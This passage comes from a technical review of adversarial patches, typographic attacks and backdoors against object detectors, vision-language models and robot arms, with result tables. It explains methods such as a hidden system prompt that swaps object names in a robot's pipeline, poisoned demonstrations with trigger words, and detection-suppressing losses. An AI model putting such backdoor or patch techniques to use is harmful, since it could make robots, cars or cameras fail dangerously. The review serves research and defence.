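| Open-vocabulary detector | max over k of sim(r_k, t) | The highest similarity between any region r_k and the text vector t for "person" |
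| Model that writes coordinates | log p(b \| q) | The probability that the model, given prompt q, writes the token b that opens the person's box |

For the detectors, the maximum means that training always pushes down the strongest remaining candidate, switching to the next once the first falls below it.

Liang and colleagues trained on 1,324 photographs with exactly one person in each and tested on 331 others. They made a single patch for each model that had to work on every photograph, so an attacker could print it in advance.

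A patch on someone's chest might also defeat a detector just by covering part of the person. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues first paste a plain gray square of the same size and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. They then replace the square with the patch and report the share of those images in which the model fails to find the person.

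The gray square does not control for the effect of a vivid pattern, but about an eighth of the photographs show people in shirts with adversarial patches made against older detectors. All eleven models find at least 95% of those people when no new patch is present, so a vivid pattern alone is not enough to hide someone.

### How often the patches worked

The table gives failure rates, in percent, for seven of the eleven models. Each cell shows the rate on the test photographs, then the rate on the Waymo images, which are 999 street photographs taken from a moving vehicle. Liang and colleagues did not use the Waymo images in training.

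| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11s (closed-set) | 78.3 → 86.1 | 72.8 → 81.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 → 62.1 | 49.4 → 8.8 | 3.4 → 16.6 | 10.8 → 36.7 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 → 40.2 | 29.9 → 1.4 | 10.7 → 18.0 | 14.3 → 20.9 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 → 25.3 | 15.6 → 22.4 | 0.7 → 0.3 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
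| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 → 35.4 | 56.7 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 1.0 → 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 → 15.4 | 53.4 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 1.9 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 → 39.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 18.7 → 38.8 |

An open vocabulary doesn't protect a detector from adversarial patches or obviously make it more vulnerable. Grounding DINO does about as badly as the closed-set models, while YOLO-World does much better, and it is unclear why. Liang and colleagues trained their patches with the same learning rate and number of rounds for every model, so a low failure rate could mean that a model is robust or that those settings produced a weak patch against it.

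The results for Grounding DINO depend heavily on its confidence threshold, which is 0.3 in the table. The patch defeats the Tiny version 81.2% of the time at 0.4, but only 4.5% of the time at 0.1. It therefore usually lowers the score of the person's box to between 0.1 and 0.3 rather than removing the box. A user could recover most of these people by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more false boxes, which the study doesn't count. Lowering the threshold does little for YOLO11s, which still fails 67.2% of the time at 0.1.

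Among the models that write coordinates, the output format largely determines how they fail. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 start each answer with a special token, and when the patch suppresses that token, they return no box. Qwen3-VL writes its coordinates as ordinary text, so it always returns a box, and the patch can only move it.

These models are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The patch for MiniCPM-V 4.6 worked 9.2% of the time with the prompt used to train it, the lowest rate of all eleven models, but between 19.7% and 42.7% of the time with three other prompts. On LFM2.5-VL-3B, rewording the prompt cut the rate from 14.3% to 2.3% or less. The rate for the original prompt is therefore not a safe guide to how either model would behave in a product.

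### Wrong boxes on street images

On the Waymo images, Grounding DINO Tiny fails about as often as before, but the share of images with no box falls from 49.4% to 8.8%, while the share with a wrong box rises from about 14% to 53%. The Base version shifts in the same direction. YOLO-World and YOLO11s still mostly return no box.

Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because the software that receives the boxes can detect a missing box but not a misplaced one. This reasoning holds for a robot following someone, since every frame should contain a person, but not for a camera watching an empty yard, where having no box is normal.

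A box drawn around the patch instead of the person can also distort estimates based on box size. If a car estimates distance from the box's height, and the box fits a patch 50 pixels tall instead of a person 250 pixels tall, the person appears five times as far away.

The "elsewhere" category is broad. It includes a box around only the person's legs, which could still make a car brake. Because detectors can report several boxes, it also includes cases where the patch removes the person's box and the detector mistakes a post for a person, even though the detector missed the real person entirely. Street scenes contain more objects like this, which may explain part of the shift.

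As with TrAP, the tests were all in software. Liang and colleagues designed the patches to survive printing but did not print any. They also list the need for full access to each model as a limitation. That may understate the threat to models whose weights anyone can download, but the limitation is more serious for a detector that its owner has tuned privately.

### Redirecting a box to a chosen object

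Making a model draw a box around one particular object is harder than hiding a person from it. In their work on the IAG backdoor, Li and colleagues tried three attacks that alter only the image given to a clean grounding model. In the first, they trained IAG's pattern generator against the clean model. In the second, they wrote "Here is the grounding target" in small letters on the object they wanted boxed. The third was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts every pixel to make the attacker's answer more likely, while keeping each within 8 levels of its original value on the 0–255 scale. The table gives success rates in percent for LLaVA, then InternVL.

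| Dataset | Generator, clean model | Written label | PGD | IAG backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefCOCO | 3.9 / 4.2 | 2.2 / 3.8 | 3.9 / 5.4 | 58.9 / 66.9 |
| Flickr30k Entities | 16.7 / 17.5 | 7.6 / 8.5 | 12.0 / 15.4 | 40.0 / 45.8 |
| ShowUI (web pages) | 4.7 / 8.3 | 0.7 / 1.7 | 3.7 / 5.0 | 25.7 / 32.3 |

The image-only attacks succeed 0.7% to 17.5% of the time, and the backdoor succeeds 25.7% to 66.9% of the time. Liang and colleagues reached 57.7% against a clean model from the same InternVL family, but their attack had a different goal. Their patch hides a person from InternVL3, so it only has to make one token unlikely, and any kind of failure by the model counts as a success. An image altered to redirect a box has to make the model write four particular numbers.

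A box with corners at (252, 368) and (492, 992) takes twelve digits. If an attack gets each of the four hundreds digits right 80% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 41% of the time, even before counting the tens digits. The attacks also had different constraints. A patch can use any colours within its square, while PGD has to keep every pixel close to the original.

Other experiments show the same difference on a single model. In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked MiniGPT-v2 with faint changes to the whole image. Attacks meant only to cause wrong answers cut accuracy from about 81% to 23%. Attacks meant to make the model box the top left corner of the image, whatever the user asked for, succeeded 61.8% of the time. But attacks meant to make it box another object in the image succeeded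 only 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for unaltered images.

So redirection is harder, but Li and colleagues' image-only attacks were also weak. Their PGD took 50 steps, each one-fiftieth of the permitted change, so a pixel reached the limit only if all 50 steps pushed it the same way. Gao and colleagues took 100 steps of one level each with a limit of 16 levels, so a pixel could reach the limit even if many steps pushed it the other way. On RefCOCO with InternVL, PGD's 5.4% was below the 8.1% that Li and colleagues got by having a clean model box an object at random.

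A better loss also helps a great deal. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked two models that tell a computer-use agent where to click. The usual loss treats every token of the answer alike, although an error in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 times as far as the same error in the ones digit. They therefore weight each digit by its place value a:

L = −Σ a · log p(target digit) / Σ a, with a = 100, 10 or 1

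In a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight. With a limit of 16 levels, this loss redirected clicks to a randomly chosen element 44.9% of the time on the model OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround, compared with 13.1% and 15.6% for the usual loss. With Li and colleagues' limit of 8 levels, the rates on a smaller sample were still 40.2% and 55.8%.

These figures are not directly comparable with IAG's 25.7% and 32.3% on web pages. The models and screenshots differ, and Ran and Zhao count only tasks that the model got right before the attack. Still, the figures suggest that a backdoor's advantage in success rate is much smaller than Li and colleagues' table implies.

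The backdoor has other advantages. Ran and Zhao need the model's weights and the user's exact instruction, and they optimise each screenshot separately. IAG's generator makes its pattern in one pass, without the user's instruction. Changes optimised for one of Ran and Zhao's two models worked on the other only 3.4% of the time in one direction and 8.7% in the other, and JPEG compression or blurring cut the success rate to under 5% on both. Compression weakened IAG but did not stop it. An attacker who expected compression could include it in the optimisation, which Ran and Zhao did not try.

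### Misleading words in the scene

Liang and colleagues noticed that their patches against coordinate-writing models contain shapes that resemble text. Many vision-language models respond to writing in an image as well as to objects, so an attacker may be able to write a word instead of optimising a patch. This is called a typographic attack, and it requires no access to the model and no computation. In the SCAM benchmark, handwritten notes in photographs lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points.

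*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) contains the closest test on an open-vocabulary detector. It pasted words into objects' bounding boxes, which misled RegionCLIP, a zero-shot detector built on CLIP. Placing a learned token before each class name reduced the effect without changing the model's weights.

This makes the poor results of Li and colleagues' written label less surprising. The label, "Here is the grounding target", does not name anything the user asked for. If the user asks for a hamburger, writing "hamburger" on another object would have been a fairer test.

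In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put a sticker with the name of the requested object in the path of a simulated household robot. In 40 of 59 trials, the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker. The robot accepted an object as its goal if its CLIP similarity score was at least 0.28. Real goal objects scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25, but the stickers scored in the same range as the real goals, so no threshold could separate stickers from real goals. The robot also stored each label in a map of the room, and in several trials it came back for the sticker after losing sight of it.

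However, Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP step themselves. They infer from the design of the robot's original detector, Detic, that it is not vulnerable, but they report no test. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when CLIP labels the objects that a detector finds. It provides little evidence about Grounding DINO, which matches regions to words differently.

Recent defences locate the parts of CLIP that carry information about written text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds them using 1,280 images and no training, in under a minute on one GPU for each of five models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) suppresses them while the model runs. Detecting a stop sign or an ambulance may require some ability to read, so a detector's owner would have to check whether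 the defence reduces accuracy on such classes.

### Patch or backdoor?

A backdoor trigger can be much smaller than an adversarial patch. In Liang and colleagues' main test, each side of the patch is half the shorter side of the person's box. If the box is 100 by 250 pixels, the patch is 50 by 50 pixels, or 10% of the box. The trigger from Raj and Arora's main tests would be 10 by 25 pixels, or 1%. If the person is 1.75 metres tall, the patch is 35 centimetres square, about the width of a shirt front, and the trigger is 7 by 17.5 centimetres, closer to the size of a large name badge.

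The two studies used different images and measures of success, so the tenfold difference in area is only a rough comparison. The smallest patch that Liang and colleagues tested covers 2.5% of this person's box, and their smaller patches were generally less effective.

| | Backdoor | Adversarial patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access before deployment | Training data, the tuning process or the checkpoint | None |
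| Knowledge of the model | From almost none (poisoned web data) to full access (TrAP) | Usually the weights, sometimes only the output scores |
| Appearance | Largely the attacker's choice | Whatever the optimisation produces |
| What it can do | Whatever the attacker trained in | Hide objects well, redirect boxes less reliably |
| Further training by the owner | Often leaves it working | May break an existing patch, but the attacker can make a new one |
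| Switching to the official weights | Removes it, if those weights are clean | No effect on a patch made against those weights |

An attacker does not always need the detector's weights. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's output scores to adjust the patch's position, texture and size by trial and error. In one example, a printed patch made a YOLO detector label a bicycle as a motorbike. The attacker still has to query the detector many times, which is easy with an online service but hard with someone else's security camera.

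Being able to choose the trigger's appearance matters when people might notice the trigger. TrAP worked on about half of the objects using a plain checkerboard as the trigger, and a backdoor attacker could in principle choose a company logo or a common sticker instead. A patch attacker can steer the optimisation towards less conspicuous patterns, but every such restriction leaves fewer patterns that could fool the detector.

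A backdoor is more persistent than a patch as long as the victim keeps the tampered model. IAG, for instance, survived further training on clean data. With TrAP, the owner can remove the learned prompts, which restores the original detector but loses the accuracy they added. Patches can go out of date when the model changes, as the printed shirts in Liang and colleagues' photographs did.

Retraining against patches helps only for a while. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly trained YOLOv10 on images with adversarial patches, then made new patches against the hardened detector. The hardened detectors did better than earlier ones, but new patches still lowered their accuracy. When the owner of a backdoored detector installs clean weights, the attacker has to get into the training or the supply chain again, whereas a patch attacker only has to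 download the new model and make new patches against it.

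## A robot arm given a compromised perception module

Installing clean detector weights does not help if the attacker has tampered with a component that runs before the detector. Many robots that follow typed or spoken instructions are built from separate programs that pass each other short messages, and these programs can come from different suppliers. In their TrojanRobot attack, Wang, Pan and colleagues (*Robot Collapse*, 2024) added their own program to such a chain. When a particular object is on the table, the program changes the names of the objects the detector has to find, so the detector accurately locates the wrong objects.

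### From an instruction to a movement

A modular robot of this sort has three parts. A language model serves as the planner, which splits the instruction into steps and identifies the objects they involve. A perception model uses the names of those objects to locate them in the camera image. A controller then runs ready-made movements, such as grasping and releasing, at those locations.

The planner can name anything the user mentions, so robot builders have used open-vocabulary detectors, such as OWL-ViT and OWLv2, and chat models that output coordinates, such as MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen-VL.

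If the user says "put the rubbish in the bin", the planner sends the names "rubbish" and "bin" to OWLv2, which returns a box for each. The controller converts the boxes into positions in the workspace, closes the gripper at the first and opens it at the second. This task took 9.8 seconds on the arm that Wang and colleagues used.

OWLv2 receives the names but not the user's sentence, and the controller works from positions. If a name changes between the planner and the detector, neither the detector nor the controller has the information needed to identify the change.

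### How TrojanRobot swaps the names

TrojanRobot intercepts the planner's message before it reaches the detector. A language model extracts the object names from the message as a list, here [rubbish, bin]. A VLM supplied by the attacker takes the list and the camera image and returns a list of names, which is unchanged if the trigger is absent. The language model then writes the returned names back into the message and the message goes to the detector.

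Wang and colleagues built the attacker's VLM in two ways. For the simpler version, they fine-tuned moondream2, a small model, on 270 examples. They used a phone to photograph scenes with and without a yellow CD, and paired the photographs with lists of object names. The model learned to reorder the list when the CD was in the scene and to repeat it unchanged otherwise.

The other version needs no training. The attacker gives a large VLM a hidden system prompt describing the trigger and what to do when it appears. The description has to be specific enough to match one object, such as "yellow CD", because "CD" alone could match several. After delivery, the model checks each camera image for the trigger. Strictly speaking, this is a concealed instruction rather than a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't plant it during training.

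The table shows how the three variants of the hidden prompt affect the rubbish task, with "cup" as an invented example of an attacker's target.

| Variant | Names that reach the detector | What the arm then tries to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | rubbish, bin | Put the rubbish in the bin |
| Permutation | bin, rubbish | Pick up the bin and take it to the rubbish |
| Stagnation | rubbish, rubbish | Pick up the rubbish and put it back |
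| Intentional | rubbish, cup | Put the rubbish in the cup |

OWLv2's weights stay clean, so their hash would match the official release and a search for triggers inside the detector would find nothing. Running the same image through an untampered copy would expose the attack only if that copy received the planner's original words. If both copies received the altered names, both would correctly box the bin, because it is the object named in the query.

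### Results on a UR3e arm

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a UR3e, a six-jointed arm, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. They wrote 18 everyday tasks and ran them three times with each of four perception models. The table gives the percentage of tasks the untampered robot completed, then each version's attack success rate when its trigger was present.

| Perception model | Untampered robot | Fine-tuned moondream2 | Permutation | Stagnation | Intentional |
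| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWLv2 | 35 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 19 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 31 | 9 | 24 | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 89 | 19 | 50 | 72 | 83 |
| Qwen-VL-Max-Latest | 80 | 24 | 48 | 74 | 76 |

The attack does rather badly with OWLv2, the only open-vocabulary detector in the table, but the robot completes only about a third of its tasks with OWLv2 even without an attack. The arm can't take the bin to the rubbish if OWLv2 finds neither. With Qwen-VL-Max, the robot completes 16 of the 18 tasks, and the intentional attack works on 15 of 18. An owner who switches to a better perception model would therefore probably make the attack more reliable too.

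The zero for MiniGPT-v2 is odd, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it. MiniGPT-v2 may have been unable to locate the attacker's chosen object. If all 18 tasks used the same object, this would have made every run fail.

The variants are also hard to rank by strength because each had a different trigger: a blue block for permutation, a textured pen for stagnation and the yellow CD for the intentional attack. When tested on its own, the hidden-prompt model gave the attacker's answer for 78% of images with the block or the pen and for all images with the CD. Some of the difference between the variants may be because a yellow CD is easier to recognise.

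With Qwen-VL-Max, permutation lowered the robot's success rate without a trigger from 89% to 72%, or by three tasks in 18, a drop that an owner might notice. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as not significant. The other two variants left the rate at 89%.

The fine-tuned version failed mainly because it often missed the CD. It altered the list correctly for 38% of test photos taken with the phone used in training, and for 22% and 32% of those taken with two cameras mounted on robot arms. It never altered the list correctly when the camera's angle to the object was between 60 and 75 degrees.

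All the attacks worked better in simulation. Across four simulated systems, the three hidden-prompt variants succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on average, compared with 35% to 56% on the real arm. Success rates measured only in simulation therefore probably overstate how well an attack would work on a real robot.

### Six defences and one that nobody tried

Wang and colleagues tried four defences that alter the camera image before the compromised VLM receives it: JPEG compression, random noise, blurring and elastic distortion. None made much difference. The largest drop for a hidden-prompt variant was from 100% to 91%, for the intentional attack under elastic distortion. This is unsurprising because the trigger is an ordinary object, a CD, and an image clear enough for the robot to recognise the rubbish will usually show a recognisable CD too.

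The other two defences change the compromised model. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, cut the fine-tuned version's success on test images from 31% to 26%, and further fine-tuning cut it to 27%. Neither can be used against the hidden prompt when the robot's owner can access the model only through an online interface.

The experiments did not include a check on the messages. The owner could log the names that leave the planner and the names that reach the detector, then compare them. For the rubbish task, the log would show "rubbish, bin" leaving the planner and "bin, rubbish" reaching the detector. A legitimate service might also change the names, for example from "rubbish" to "crumpled paper", so the check would have to compare meanings and track which object goes where. This is harder than comparing spellings but easier than finding an unknown trigger in an image.

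### Who could insert the module?

The attack depends on someone installing the attacker's program. Wang and colleagues imagine a warehouse or laboratory that pays an outside service to locate objects or reword the detector's prompts. The service connects through an online interface or ROS, a common framework for linking a robot's programs. This is plausible, but they name no company that has bought such a service and been deceived. A tampered software package, as in the Ultralytics compromise, would be another way to install the program.

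An attacker who writes the module's code or runs it as a hosted service would hardly need a backdoor, as with software placed between a camera and a model. A few lines of code could swap two object names at a chosen hour. A hosted service receives the robot's camera images, and its operator could change the answers at any time. Wang and colleagues exclude these possibilities by assuming that the module stays fixed after delivery and that the attacker has no further contact with it. A visual trigger is most useful under those assumptions, for example on a robot with no outside connection.

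Someone also has to put the trigger in view. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that such robots commonly work in closed workshops and sorting stations, so placing a visual trigger there would require help from authorised staff. Their attack instead uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, and they describe the attacker as a maintenance technician. A technician could often sabotage the robot more simply, although a backdoor would be harder to trace to them.

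This objection is somewhat weaker if the trigger is a common object. A blue mug may turn up on a workbench without the attacker's help, but then the attacker cannot choose when the robot fails. That would suit someone who wanted to make a competitor's product look unreliable, but not one who wanted to cause a particular accident.

### Backdoors in models that output movements

Much recent work on robot backdoors concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction, usually with the arm's joint positions, and outputs movements. It doesn't pass a list of names to a separate detector, so there is no list for an attacker to rewrite or an owner to check. The attacker has to tamper with the training instead.

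Outsiders can more realistically plant a backdoor through shared training data than through a purchased module. Owners of low-cost arms pool recorded demonstrations through LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a small VLA model on 320 demonstrations of an arm placing a Lego brick on a black square. They added three poisoned demonstrations that paired the made-up word "!Imperio" in the instruction with a single fixed arm position. The arm then completed the task in about half of the runs without the word and in none of the 90 runs with it.

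With one poisoned demonstration in the training data, the success rate fell to 6.7% when the instruction contained the unusual trigger word. Poisoning explains only part of that drop, because a model trained only on clean data succeeded just 27.8% of the time with the same word in the instruction. In a dataset the size of LeRobot's community collection, which has about 22,900 demonstrations, the same share of poisoned data would be roughly 230 demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera did not test whether the attack works at that scale, or whether a handful of poisoned demonstrations would still be enough.

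The owner may also download a backdoored VLA model and tune it on their own clean data, which often erases the backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked for the parts that tuning barely changes. They tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how far each part's weights moved, the same movement scaled by the weights' influence on the loss, and how much the part's outputs changed. The image encoder and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. The researchers therefore trained the backdoor into the stable parts only, with a blue mug as the trigger, and froze the rest.

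In simulation, the robot tuned on clean data completed 92% to 98% of its tasks without the mug in view and at most 5.4% with it. When Zhou and colleagues trained the backdoor into the whole model instead, the tuned robot still completed 36% to 67% of its tasks with the mug in view.

They then repeated the attack on a real arm, a Franka Research 3. The table gives task success in percent.

| Task | Clean model, no mug | Clean model, mug | Backdoored model, no mug | Backdoored model, mug | Reported ASR |
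| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knock an object over | 46 | 45 | 44 | 8 | 78.6 |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24 | 24 | 23 | 6 | 71.9 |
| Put an object in a box | 18 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 88.9 |

The ASR here is relative to what a clean model can do:

ASR = (1 − b₁/c₁) · (b₀/c₀)

Here b is the backdoored model's success rate and c is the clean model's, with the mug (1) or without it (0). For the first task, this is (1 − 8/45) · (44/46), or 0.786. The average across tasks is 79.8%, although the mug lowered the backdoored robot's average success by only 23 percentage points, from 28.3% to 5.3%. The robot failed 95% of the time with the mug and 72% of the time without it, so an owner watching it might not connect its failures with the mug.

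Making the arm do something specific is harder. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 4% of the training data for a VLA model called π₀-fast so that it would carry out a complete task of the attacker's choosing when a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the word "magic". In one case, the arm had to pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in the rubbish can. On a real Franka arm, the triggered model carried out the attacker's task in 50% of trials, and without the trigger it did the user's task in 60%.

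In simulation, asking another language model to flag suspicious instructions lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 55%. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction stopped the attack completely, but also stopped the robot from doing any of its normal tasks.

TrojanRobot can only redirect the arm to different objects, while a VLA backdoor can also make it perform a new movement. *AttackVLA* and *TMT* (2026) both describe attacks that make the gripper open partway through a task. *TMT* also proposes a way to detect such backdoors while the robot runs. Newer work includes *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), on backdoors that need only 1% poisoning, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026). None of the physical VLA tests involved an open-vocabulary detector.

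Guo and colleagues ran a version of TrojanRobot on five end-to-end robot models to compare it with their own attack. It made tasks fail in 36% to 71% of triggered trials on a real arm. But those models have no separate detector to send altered names to, so the result is weak evidence of how well TrojanRobot works as Wang and colleagues designed it.

### When a wrong box becomes a movement

A robot's controller acts on a detector's bounding box within seconds, usually without human approval, whereas a person can correct a wrong box in a photo archive before anyone uses it. The rubbish task took 10.9 seconds with the compromised module and no trigger, and between 9.9 and 10.7 seconds with a trigger. A supervisor would have little time to step in and could not tell from the robot's speed that anything was wrong.

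Industrial arms have safety systems that limit speed, torque and contact force, but a backdoor can work within those limits. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, for two commercial arms that sorted screws and packed parts. Their model maps images to movements and takes no instructions. The triggers were common workshop objects at the edge of the overhead camera's view. The arms dropped the chosen item while lifting it in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs with a trigger present, and completed their normal task equally often without one.

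Opening a gripper is an ordinary movement, so a monitor that checks only forces and joint positions should accept it. Such a monitor limits how the arm moves but does not check which object it has picked up. Zhang and colleagues did not run one in their tests, but the same reasoning also applies to TrojanRobot.

These limits still matter when people work beside the arm, because a slow arm that stops on contact is less likely to injure someone in its way. However, they don't prevent the arm from handing a laboratory worker the wrong bottle. Guo and colleagues list other physical risks, including pressing too hard on something fragile and moving unexpectedly towards a person.

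Some mistakes are also permanent, such as dropping a glass or mixing two chemicals. Before such steps, the robot could show a person the box next to the planner's original word and wait for approval. With TrojanRobot active, the screen would show "rubbish" beside a box around the bin, as long as the word came from the planner and not from the compromised module. Approving every movement would be impractical for Zhang and colleagues' sorting arm, which completed about three cycles a minute, but an owner could require approval only for the few steps that cannot be undone.

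## Triggers on road signs and vehicles

A car's cameras see a sign from changing distances and angles, in rain, glare and shadow, so a trigger stuck to the sign has to work in all these conditions. Most of the evidence on whether triggers can do this comes from closed-set detectors. The main road-sign experiments did not test Grounding DINO, YOLO-World or any other open-vocabulary model, so applying their results to such models requires further argument.

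### BadDet and its four attacks

The first systematic backdoor attacks on object detectors used data poisoning alone. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) pasted a small, half-transparent chessboard into some training images and changed the annotations to match the behaviour they wanted. They then used ordinary training for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and YOLOv3, which does both in one pass. The target class was "person".

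The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for Faster R-CNN, then for YOLOv3. The last column shows the rates after Chan and colleagues trained the poisoned COCO models further on a clean dataset, PASCAL VOC.

| Effect of the trigger | Images poisoned | ASR on COCO | ASR after clean training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a person who is not there | 10% | 95.4 / 95.8 | 93.8 / 92.1 |
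| Labels the object at the trigger a person | 30% | 62.8 / 59.4 | 18.1 / 17.6 |
| Labels every object in the image a person | 30% | 47.4 / 48.5 | 13.9 / 14.5 |
| Hides the person at the trigger | 20% | 80.0 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 50.9 |

Making the detector report a person who isn't there is the easiest attack, because the detector only has to recognise the chessboard, whatever is behind it. Hiding a person is harder because the detector has to learn to disregard strong evidence of a person when the chessboard is present. Chan and colleagues also tested clean detectors on images with the chessboard pasted onto people. These detectors missed fewer than 5% of the people, so the attack did not work simply by covering people up.

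The misclassification attacks mostly faded after clean training. Chan and colleagues suggest this happened because the two datasets define some classes differently. For example, VOC labels monitors and laptops as "tv", but COCO does not. After clean training, the trigger still made the detector label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of TVs.

All of these triggers were digital. Chan and colleagues wrote that the attacks could also work in the physical world, but they did not test this.

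### Pasted triggers and real ones

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), Doan, Nguyen and colleagues put real trigger objects on traffic signs and vehicles and filmed them from moving cars and drones. They found that the usual method of pasting triggers into training images "does not lead to effective attacks against detectors in the real world".

For face recognition, by contrast, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reported that an attacker could train a model on digitally inserted triggers and then activate the backdoor by wearing the real object. A likely reason for the difference is that a face classifier usually receives a cropped face of roughly constant size, while a sign in a detector's input may be 30 pixels across and, seconds later, 300. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*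 (2023) also attributes the weakness of earlier attacks to physical conditions, and varies the trigger's size in training to imitate distance.

Doan and colleagues' method, Morphing, puts pictures of real triggers into the training images. In their videos, the trigger makes detectors label give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Other clips in *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* show detectors failing to detect stop, give-way and keep-left signs.

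Physical triggers have also worked from a moving vehicle on a different task, lane detection. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes tests on real roads with a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned vehicle. When the trigger was in view, the small vehicle's model mistook a right turn for a left turn.

### BadDet+ and its stricter tests

As with TrAP, the usual ASR for misclassification counts an attack as successful even if the detector also reports the correct label, in which case the car might still obey the sign. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects whose original class the detector still reports. A successful misclassification attack has a high ASR and a low TDR.

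To measure disappearance, they count how many individual objects vanish, because a low mAP can have other causes. One earlier attack reduced the mAP of FCOS, a closed-set detector, to 4.9 on triggered COCO images, but the detector still found 71% of the triggered objects. Duplicate and misplaced boxes had lowered the score. The best evidence that TrAP, the prompt-tuning attack on Grounding DINO, hides objects is also a drop in AP, so it calls for some caution. However, FCOS's false boxes probably came from training on boxes of zero size, which TrAP does not do.

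Dunnett and colleagues also changed the attack, from data poisoning to training manipulation. They add a penalty to the detector's normal loss:

L = L_det + λ · Σ −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

The sum covers every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object closely enough. z is the raw score that the box gives to the object's true class, σ is the sigmoid function, τ is a threshold, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If z is 4 above the threshold, the penalty is about 4 and lowers the score strongly during training. If z is 4 below, the penalty is about 0.02 and has almost no effect on the score. The changed annotations train the detector to give the box the attacker's label in a misclassification attack, or to treat it as background in a disappearance attack.

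The training images came from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. The trigger was a blue square whose width was a tenth of the sign's shorter side. The test images were more Mapillary images with the square pasted in, and Doan and colleagues' images of signs with a physical square attached. The table gives the misclassification results in percent, averaged over three trigger positions. "DINO" is the closed-set detector that Grounding DINO extends.

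| Detector | Attack | Pasted: ASR | Pasted: TDR | Real trigger: ASR | Real trigger: TDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | BadDet | 93.3 | 34.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 96.4 | 6.8 | 85.2 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 95.7 | 85.7 | 94.1 | 99.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 97.8 | 4.1 | 89.8 | 26.8 |
| DINO | BadDet | 94.1 | 5.8 | 79.8 | 22.2 |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 95.7 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
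| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 96.6 | 3.1 | 82.1 | 21.8 |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 92.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 | 30.9 |

BadDet works well on real triggers when judged by ASR alone, which seems to contradict the findings of Doan and colleagues. The TDR explains part of the conflict. Faster R-CNN outputs the attacker's label for 94% of the signs but also the correct label for 99%, so the attack adds a label without removing the true one. On DINO and YOLOv5, however, BadDet also succeeds when judged by TDR, even though it uses only pasted triggers in training.

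The two groups also disagree about Morphing. Doan and colleagues call it remarkably successful, but Dunnett and colleagues' version reached an ASR of only 42% on DINO with real triggers. The outcome evidently depends a lot on training details, and a plain blue square may survive blur better than most triggers.

The disappearance results show a clearer gap between pasted and real triggers. The data-poisoning attack in this table deletes the annotations of triggered objects.

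| Detector | Data poisoning: ASR, pasted → real | BadDet+: ASR, pasted → real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | 59.0 → 14.5 | 93.8 → 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 → 0.5 | 94.9 → 62.0 |
| DINO | 94.4 → 70.3 | 97.8 → 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 → 35.5 | 93.0 → 65.6 |

BadDet+ loses between 13 and 34 points with a real trigger but still hides most of the signs. The failed attack on Faster R-CNN serves as a rough control. That detector missed only 0.5% of the signs with a real square, so the square does not hide signs from it without a working backdoor.

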